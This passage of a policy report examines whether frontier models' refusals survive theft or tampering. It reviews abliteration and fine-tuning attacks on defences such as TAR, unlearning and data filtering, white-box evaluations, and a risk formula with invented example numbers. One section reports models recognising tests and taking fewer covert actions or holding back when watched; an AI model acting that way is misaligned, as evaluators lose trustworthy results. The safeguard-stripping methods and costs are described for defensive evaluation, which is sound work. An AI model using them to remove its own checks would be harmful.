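SEAM barely helped. TAR looks much better, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 21 points, a loss few companies would accept in a product they want to sell. Attackers lost very little capability by using abliteration, since none of the three MMLU scores fell by more than 1.5 points and TAR's rose slightly.

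The figures after the attack count a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked. Someone who has the weights can try them all, since nobody limits their attempts, but this takes more work. When Kuo and colleagues chose one variant in advance, the success rate was 58% against SEAM and only 6% against TAR, hardly more than with no attack. So TAR may withstand an attacker who tries only one variant. However, in a separate experiment with the same base model and benchmark but a different setup, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR. A safety case that quoted only the 26% would be very misleading.

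Kuo and colleagues also tried adding simulated abliteration to the training. This fix lowered abliteration's success rate on the Llama model from 99% to 65% in that second experiment, but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR lowered abliteration's success rate to 67% and fine-tuning's from 77% to 43%. On a small Gemma model, the fix alone also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Despite these improvements, an attacker who succeeds 43% of the time can ask again or switch methods.

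Hossain and colleagues got similar results from a wider range of defences. They applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, about the level of guessing, and the models still gave harmful answers after an attack.

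Two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, did better when Hossain and colleagues tested them against a weakened attack, with short training and only a small share of harmful data. After some tuning, Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on one of the Llama models the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. A thief has no reason to limit the attack this way, but a customer of a fine-tuning API might have to, because the host can screen the data and limit the training. Tamper-resistant training could therefore be more useful in the part of a safety case about fine-tuning customers than in the part about theft.

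### Unlearning, and how a test can mislead

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and unlearning is supposed to remove it. The developer trains the model further so that its internal signals on a dangerous topic become something like random noise, while its signals on other topics stay the same. If this worked, an attacker who removed the refusals would find no dangerous knowledge on that topic in the model.

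Casper and colleagues found a large gap between what developers claim for tamper-resistant methods and what others find when they test them. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers combined it with unlearning and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. But when researchers attack somebody else's defence, Casper and colleagues write, the best methods last only several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that attackers can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with just dozens of examples.

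Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, investigated why the original tests had been so optimistic. One of their case studies is the version of TAR meant to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. This model scored about 25% on a test of four-option multiple-choice questions, which is what a model that knows nothing should score. When its developers then attacked it with fine-tuning, two of the attacks that Qi and colleagues later re-examined failed completely, and a third raised the score only to about 45%.

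Qi and colleagues reran the same three attacks five times each with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which affects things like the order in which the model sees the training examples. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so the developers had reported them correctly. But the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before any unlearning.

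A single run tells a safety case very little, because an attacker can keep trying and only has to succeed once. If each attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker should expect to spend

*c*/*p*

before one works. At $100 an attempt and a one-in-five chance, that is $500. A defence that merely makes attacks unreliable raises the price fivefold here, which is not much when the starting price is so low.

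Averages can also hide a safeguard's weakness. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the mean result in their main table, but a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. Twenty of the attacks were also the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. The test format can hide knowledge that the model still has. An earlier version of the TAR model scored 25% on questions in the standard format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues asked them in an ordinary chat format and read its full answers.

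The most damaging finding is that "unlearned" knowledge came back after training on material that did not contain it. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text it was never meant to unlearn restored much of its score on the weapons-related questions. With RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour. So the two methods had apparently made the knowledge hard to reach without deleting it.

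Unlearning also had side effects that the first tests missed. A later version of the TAR model no longer revealed knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned when the question format changed, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions and did worse on a wider range of tasks. It also answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

Qi and colleagues leave open the possibility of durable safeguards, but they want developers to make narrower claims about them, similar to the ratings for household safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use this rating to decide what to keep in the safe and how quickly someone must respond to the alarm, without assuming the safe is burglar-proof. Developers who make claims about a model's refusals should likewise specify which kinds of tampering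 the testers used, how many times they repeated each one, what they spent, and how the model did in the worst case. Reviewers should give little weight to a claim supported only by an average or by tests of one kind of attack.

### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, it may be better to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The first filter needed little compute and flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In some versions, a small language model then checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

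Filtering held up much better than any defence added after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the topic. O'Brien and colleagues say this is more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, as expected if the models never had it, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models matched the unfiltered one on other subjects.

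O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about biological threats, hoping that attackers would then get wrong answers. This training had no convincing benefit beyond that of filtering, and it often increased the models' measured knowledge.

Filtering has drawbacks that these tests would not show. The stricter filter removed over 8% of the documents, many of them harmless, and a company whose customers include vaccine researchers might not want to lose that much biology data. A developer also has to decide on the filter before training begins. Applying it to a finished model would mean training the model again, which would be enormously expensive for a frontier model.

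The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about biological threats about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Someone who already has the right document needs the model less. The danger is greater if the model can find, combine and explain documents that a novice would not understand, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of how well large filtered models do this.

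This weakness can be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could filter the model's training data and let trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material. Vaccine researchers could then use the biology that had been filtered out. A thief who copied only the weights would not get the database, but the developer would have to protect it separately, preferably on different machines.

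Other evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and co-authors in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They think filtering works best for removing a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for a narrow specialism or a general tendency such as toxicity. It is also unclear how filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute names data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that give testers full access. But its staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so its view should not count as independent confirmation.

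Unlike tamper-resistant training, which is evidence that safeguards would hold, filtering is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It therefore counts towards an inability safety case, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, but such a case would need tests on the model the developer deploys. The study's models were small and far from the state of the art, and its questions tested harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

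### Would a stolen closed model be any different?

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The best closed models are probably far larger, and their developers don't publish how they train them. But size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. In smaller follow-up tests by Hossain and colleagues, which used one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter relatives. Hadley cites experiments that removed refusals from Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, but he adds that removing them at this scale has uncertain results and often damages the model's performance.

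When Young compared five pairs of older and newer models, some of the newer ones were harder to strip of safeguards and some were easier, and the answer could change with the method. Young put the same limited effort into each model and counted how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused. After methods that target refusal directions, the newer models' refusal rates were between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than those of the older ones. After a newer method that does not look for directions, they were between 26 points lower and 34 points higher. Young ran the newer method only once per model, so the individual figures are uncertain.

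Some of this variation may come from how developers teach refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes training models to start their refusals in 8 or 16 different ways. Abliteration lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and about 38 with 16. The developer of a closed-weight model could have trained it in a similar way, perhaps without intending to make its refusals more durable, or it may have relied on external safeguards instead.

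The fine-tuning attacks on older closed models also provide some direct evidence, because a thief could do at least as much, with no host to screen the data. But nobody outside the companies can say whether the safeguards on current closed models would resist removal. Hadley wrote in July 2026 that this was not publicly known even for the newest open-weight models of frontier size.

A developer should not take this uncertainty as reassurance, because it has the weights and the staff to try removing its own model's safeguards. The next section covers what such a test can show. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to remove the model's guardrails, but Casper and colleagues point to one close example, gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned adversarially before release. A company that can do this before an open release can also do it for its closed models.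 Until it does, a reviewer should assume that a competent thief could remove the model's refusals.

### The cost of removal and the cost of theft

What a thief pays in total is roughly

*A* + *R*

where *A* is the cost of getting the weights and *R* is the cost of removing the safeguards. The defences in this section raise only *R*, so they deter a thief only if *R* is a substantial part of the total.

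Removing a model's safeguards currently costs little compared with what a well-funded attacker could spend on stealing the model. Removing them from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $200 in 2023. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. The criminal gang RAND describes has a budget of up to $1 million for a single operation. Nobody has published what it would cost to steal a frontier model, but if the gang spent its whole budget on the theft, spending another $200 to remove the safeguards would add 0.02% to the total.

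Suppose that removing the refusals from a frontier model costs 100 times as much because the model is larger. The cost would be $20,000, or 2% of the gang's budget. A defence would have to make removal another 50 times as expensive to double the gang's total spending, and no post-training defence has come close to that in independent tests. For thieves at this level, a safety case should set the chance of defeating the refusals at or near 1 and base its argument on the security of the weights or on what the model could do without refusals.

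Filtering might raise the cost of an attack more, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took their attack data from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, though it covers chemical and cyber security as well as biology. They suggest that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Their own data was fairly harmless, and dangerous material could be harder to collect. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of it an attack would need. A state with its own weapons programme might already have plenty, while a ransomware gang probably would not know how to start collecting it.

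The comparison also changes when the weights are easy to get. For an engineer who already has access, or someone who downloads a leaked copy, obtaining the weights (*A*) takes almost no effort, so removing the safeguards (*R*) is most of the work. If removal took weeks and specialist knowledge, that would stop some of these people. But once somebody posts a stripped version, *R* falls to zero for everyone else, so durable refusals would delay the harm only until the most capable person with a copy removed them and shared the result.

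## What white-box tests show about a closed model

If a competent thief can probably remove a stolen model's refusals, the developer needs to know what the model can do without them. White-box tests, in which testers change a model's weights or internal signals before questioning it, can measure this. Some researchers also recommend such tests for models that nobody has stolen, because tampering may expose weaknesses that a future jailbreak could exploit. A safety case should keep the two uses apart, because a bad result is direct evidence against a claim about stolen copies but only a warning about the hosted service.

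### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which FAR.AI published in July 2025, estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

*E* = *A* × *C*

where *A* is the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects and *C* is its compliance rate, the share of dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is *E* for the stripped model minus *E* for the original.

The toolkit measures accuracy using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless, but models that do well on them probably have more dangerous knowledge. The toolkit records whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal cannot hide the model's knowledge. To measure compliance, the toolkit uses open-ended requests for help with attacks, including 283 about biological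 weapons. An automated grader decides whether the model complied, but nobody checks whether the model's answers would work.

The example below uses accuracy figures close to those of the smallest and largest Llama 3 models in the study. The compliance figures are made up.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with safeguards | 55% | 4% | 0.02 |
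| Small, stripped | 55% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Large, with safeguards | 85% | 4% | 0.03 |
| Large, stripped | 85% | 90% | 0.77 |

The safety gap is about 0.47 for the small model and 0.73 for the large one.

The real results followed this pattern. Across five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while stripped versions complied with up to 95%. The gap between original and stripped versions therefore grew with size, as it did across five Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. With safeguards on, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. Someone who tested only those versions would have concluded that the largest model was about as safe as the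 smallest.

The score is useful for comparing models, but it is not the chance that a thief succeeds. A model that guessed every answer and refused nothing would still score 0.25. After correcting for guessing, the large model's gap in the example is twice the small model's, rather than about one and a half times. Multiplying the two measurements also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless exam questions. If it is less accurate, the score is too high.

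The score could also be too low. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that the toolkit has only two ways to remove safeguards and uses small training datasets, so a determined attacker might get more out of a model. The method a thief uses also affects how well the stolen model works afterwards. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but abliteration hardly affected it.

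### Why developers test helpful-only models

The developer of a closed model can often skip the removal step by training a helpful-only version itself. Its testers can then measure the model's knowledge without weeks of jailbreaking, and refusals can't cause a low score.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, required testers to "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" when checking whether a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. They had to test versions without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, expert prompting and software that helps the model use tools. Anthropic left some safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it, but said such improvements were very difficult to estimate.

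This instruction applied only to deciding whether a model needed stronger safeguards, not to the later red-teaming of those safeguards. So the policy shows that Anthropic allowed for theft when it measured its models' capabilities, but it is not evidence that the safeguards would still work after a theft.

A helpful-only model is also just an approximation of the model a thief would have. The developer made it carefully, with its own data and training methods, so it may work better than a version from which an amateur has removed the safety training. But a well-funded thief might further train the stolen model in biology or hacking, and a test of the helpful-only version would then underestimate the danger.

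### Training gpt-oss to do harm

OpenAI tested the effects of that extra training before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without making it worse at general science questions. They then trained one version in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another in hacking, on 264 practice challenges.

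One of the biology tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the version trained for harm beat the approximate score of human experts. That version still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, using a helpful-only version of o3 for biology. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two scored about the same on average. In hacking, gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the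 company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The study's results are weaker evidence about a stolen o3 than about gpt-oss. OpenAI removed o3's refusals for the biology comparison but did not train it for harmful tasks, so o3's scores are a minimum for what a thief with the same budget could achieve. The results are even weaker evidence about the closed models of late 2026. In 2025 no model in the study could break into a simulated network unaided, and less than a year later Claude Mythos was finding zero-days in every major operating system.

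The study's method is still useful. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, and the extra training in hacking added little. So for this model, a helpful-only version with good tools would have come close to the worst case that OpenAI could produce. This supports helpful-only testing as a practical shortcut, but one model is weak evidence. A developer could check whether the shortcut works for its own models by training one of them for harm in the same way.

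### Can tampering predict future jailbreaks?

A red team can only try the jailbreaks it knows about. Engineers face a similar problem with buildings, and design them for loads well above those they expect. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) investigates whether tampering with a language model can likewise test it under harsher conditions than the attacks it is expected to face.

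Che and colleagues tried to remove Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of dangerous biology with eight unlearning methods, saving eight checkpoints from each. They added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65, and attacked each in 11 ways. Five attacks used only prompts, most of them found by automated search. The other six tampered with the model itself: two altered its internal signals, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The researchers recorded how far each attack raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions.

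Fine-tuning was nearly always at least as strong as prompting. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a private prompt attack, which only its own authors knew, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning results as a rough estimate of the most that prompts might achieve, but not as a guaranteed limit, because the private attack beat fine-tuning on the other five models.

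The ceiling was also very high. These are the scores for the best checkpoint from four of the methods, where guessing would score 25%:

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For circuit breaking, tampering gave an upper bound of 66%, but no prompt attack in the main set exceeded 28%. A reviewer who saw only the 66% would have learned almost nothing about how hard the model was to jailbreak. The methods also ranked differently under tampering, because RMU was more vulnerable than circuit breaking to prompt attacks but less vulnerable to tampering.

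Milder tampering better predicted which models would be more vulnerable to prompts. Altering internal signals, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to raise scores most on the models where prompts also raised them most. The relationship was weaker for the institute's private attack, and appeared mainly with deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result that prompts would produce on each model. With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77. It rose to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The share of the variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, therefore rose from about 59% to 69%. Including tampering attacks was a useful improvement, but prompt attacks alone already explained most of the variation that the mixed set did.

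These figures may not apply directly to a frontier model. All 65 models came from the same 8-billion-parameter original, and 64 were checkpoints from only eight methods, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 separate models would. Tampering results on WMDP also poorly predicted scores on a different biology test from the institute. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine chat models, most trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish whether tampering predicted the success of the main prompt attacks.

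Nobody appears to have published a replication on larger or newer models by early December 2026. The closest follow-up, by Hossain and colleagues, covered more model families but did not check tampering results against unseen prompt attacks. It found that post-trained models differed from base models in how well they resisted tampering, but the difference ran in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3. A relationship that holds in Llama models may therefore not hold elsewhere.

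The evidence so far supports using tampering only as an extra check on hosted models. Tampering takes little compute. The fine-tuning attacks took at most a few dozen training steps, while the best-known automated search for jailbreak prompts ran the model more than 5,000 times. Casper (2025) goes further in a talk about the research, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, and argues that resistance to tampering should be a priority for closed models too.

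### What a pass or a failure proves

A model that fails white-box tests may still be safe to offer through an API, where external safeguards apply. The failure weakens the claim that the model is safe if stolen or if customers can fine-tune it. For customers who can only send prompts, it only helps the red team decide what to test. If a little fine-tuning brings back knowledge of a particular toxin, for example, testers could spend another month trying to get the same knowledge out with prompts. If they can't, the claim that the hosted model is safe for these customers is stronger than it was before the fine-tuning test.

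A pass is harder to interpret because testers can report only the best attack they found, so a model can look safe because its testers were weak. A reviewer should ask whether more effort was still improving the results when testing stopped. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to make gpt-oss better at hacking, such as training it on successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points, which suggests they were near the limit of those methods. They still thought they might have missed some of the model's abilities, because their training data was limited and its tools were simple.

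A developer can also check whether its testers are able to find hidden skills. Researchers have built "password-locked" models, which hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. The developer could lock a known skill and ask the testers to recover it without the password. If they can't, their failure to find dangerous abilities in the real model is weak evidence that it has none.

A model can also pass a white-box test for the wrong reason. In Che and colleagues' experiments, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the score of the best TAR checkpoint by more than 10 points. But the checkpoint resisted attack partly because it could barely write. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original Llama model.

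Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Such a model could pass only because it behaves better, or deliberately underperforms, during the test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes an experiment on o3. When researchers removed the parts of o3's written reasoning that mentioned a possible test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The researchers needed more than ordinary access because customers cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way.

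A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic searched the internal signals of Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, while its written reasoning mentioned this in only 0.8%. These experiments were about misbehaviour rather than dangerous knowledge, but if a helpful-only model held back in a biology test, the result would understate the harm that could follow from the model's theft.

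### Who can run the tests?

Only the developer and the people it lets in can run white-box tests on a closed model. Their access has been limited. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, collected details from company surveys and published documents in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). For three closed models, it lists the most that outside testers got before release:

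| Model | Deepest access | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, with no filters | Between two and three weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary model, with filters off | Between three and five weeks |
| Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, with no filters | More than five weeks |

Testers with a helpful-only model could estimate part of what a thief would gain, but they could not have repeated Che and colleagues' experiments, which require access to the weights or internal signals. Charnock and colleagues count prompting a helpful-only model as black-box access because the tester sees only the answers. So a safety case that cites "external testing without safeguards" may not include any white-box tests. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

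Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to fine-tune the model, test versions with fewer safeguards and see its activations. It also argues that they should be able to use the same methods as the company's own testers unless the company can show this is unnecessary. Such access would be especially valuable in a safety case, because the developer otherwise chooses the test, runs it and decides what to publish.

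In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that an open letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for this. The same month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) noted that outsiders had often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A thief might steal a different checkpoint, which those tests would not have covered.

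OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The head of research at Apollo, one of the four, soon complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

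Even full access of this kind might produce no evidence about the risks from theft. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the research institute GovAI, recommends starting with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. These are sensible priorities for risks inside the company, but a developer could host such an assessment for a year without anyone measuring what its model can do with the safeguards removed. The developer would have to request that test separately.

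Deeper access also adds risk, because every evaluator who gets it becomes another possible insider. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyber attack, and that the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its design. They think companies can manage these risks with tools that keep the weights on the developer's servers, or by having evaluators work on site. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise recommends that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical testing. A developer that follows this advice should add the evaluators to its list of insiders and apply the same logging and approval rules to them.

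Outside testing will probably become more common soon. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six US companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. A safety case that cites an auditor's conclusions should specify which version of the model the auditor tested, whether the auditor could change the weights or only send prompts, and how long the work took.

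## Estimating the added risk

White-box tests can show how much harm a model might do without its safeguards. A developer still has to combine that result with the chance that someone gets hold of such a model. The rough formula from the start of the report does this for each route to white-box access, such as theft, insiders or a fine-tuning API. The added risk per year is

*p* × *s* × *H*

where *p* is the chance of access by that route within a year, *s* is the chance that the attackers then remove the safeguards, and *H* is the harm expected from the stripped model for as long as it adds danger. *H* counts only harm that would not have happened anyway. If a stripped model adds *h* units of harm a year for *t* years, then *H* = *h* × *t*.

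The developer adds the risk from each route to the risk from people who use the ordinary interface, then compares the total with a threshold. The developer can estimate the interface risk with the uplift model that Clymer and colleagues built. They set their threshold by converting the qualitative risk levels in a company's safety policy into numbers, and suggest measuring harm in expected deaths per year or in financial damage.

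### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. The threshold is 1.0 unit of expected harm a year, and the interface contributes 0.4. Thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the weights in a given year and remove the safeguards 95% of the time. The stripped model then adds 50 units a year, and it does so for one year. Theft therefore adds

0.02 × 0.95 × 50 = 0.95

The total is 1.35, so the safety case fails. If the developer had left theft out, it would have reported 0.4 and passed easily.

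| Change | Theft adds | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.35 | Fails |
| Removal succeeds 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.90 | Passes |
| Chance of theft falls to 1% | 0.475 | 0.875 | Passes |

Either change would be enough, but the evidence for a removal rate of 50% is weaker. No defence added after training has held up against a full range of attacks in independent tests, so a developer would struggle to justify that rate. The rate also has to cover repeated attempts. If each attempt works half the time, a thief who makes four independent attempts has about a 94% chance of success.

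A claim that the company has halved the chance of theft is easier to support than an estimate of the chance itself. Suppose the security team judges that half the risk comes from a research server where someone left old helpful-only checkpoints. If the company deletes them, a reviewer can confirm that they are gone, but not that the chance of theft was, say, 2% beforehand.

A developer could also try to reduce the harm that the stripped model adds. With the other numbers unchanged, the case passes if that harm is no more than about 31 units. Filtering the training data might reduce it that far, and the developer could check by testing a helpful-only version of the model.

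### Once open models catch up

A stolen model adds little danger once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model and strip its refusals. If that happens three months after the theft, *H* falls from 50 to 12.5. Theft then adds about 0.24, and the total is about 0.64. The safety case passes even though the developer hasn't improved its security or its safeguards.

Google accepts a more cautious version of this argument. Under its framework, it may adjust the recommended security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This compares the model with ones people can already use. A developer that counts on open models catching up in three months needs more evidence, because it is making a forecast.

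The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Other major open models were 71 to 175 days behind at launch.

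These figures describe how long open models took to match older closed models. The developer needs to know how long its newest model will stay ahead, which isn't known yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who took a model four months before its release would have a seven-month lead if open models matched it three months after release.

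Open models seem to be further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on a hacking index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. One possible reason is that some open models have trained on material close to the public questions.

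In the worked example, the choice between these figures decides the result:

| Lead | Evidence for a lead of this length | *H* | Theft adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka, general ability | 12.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general ability | 16.7 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 7 months | Barry, hacking, upper figure | 29.2 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 10 months | *How far behind are open models?*, private tests, upper figure | 41.7 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

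The case fails if the lead is longer than about seven and a half months.

An average can mislead because a safety case is usually about one dangerous skill, and companies can strengthen or weaken that skill through training. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it then beat Claude Fable 5, a model about two months older, on a test of finding known security flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot instead deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. Someone who saw only Kimi's general score could conclude that open models had caught up at writing attacks, the skill Moonshot had reduced.

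The answer also depends on how testers measure the skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the same model matched a closed model from December 2025 on general ability and one from February 2026 on hacking. The general figure therefore overstated GLM-5.2's gap in hacking, but the figures from Raschka and Barry suggest that a general figure can also understate that gap.

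None of these hacking results can be applied to biological weapons, and AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its tests. A developer worried about biology should strip the safeguards from the best open models itself and compare them with its own helpful-only model on the same questions. If the open models do as well, there is a strong argument that a stolen copy adds little risk. If they don't, the developer has to estimate how long they will take to catch up, and should give the estimate as a range.

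Dividing a year's harm evenly into months is also doubtful. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and Anthropic used it this way with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, GLM-5.3 gave everyone strong abilities of the same kind. Someone who had stolen Mythos in its first week could have attacked while most of those flaws were still open. If 30 of the 50 units of harm fall in the first three months, theft adds 0.57 and the total is 0.97, just below the threshold.

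Some harm continues after open models have caught up. Google warns that a model able to speed up AI research could help a thief build even more powerful models, with possibly long-lasting consequences. A three-month limit on *H* makes no sense for that kind of harm.

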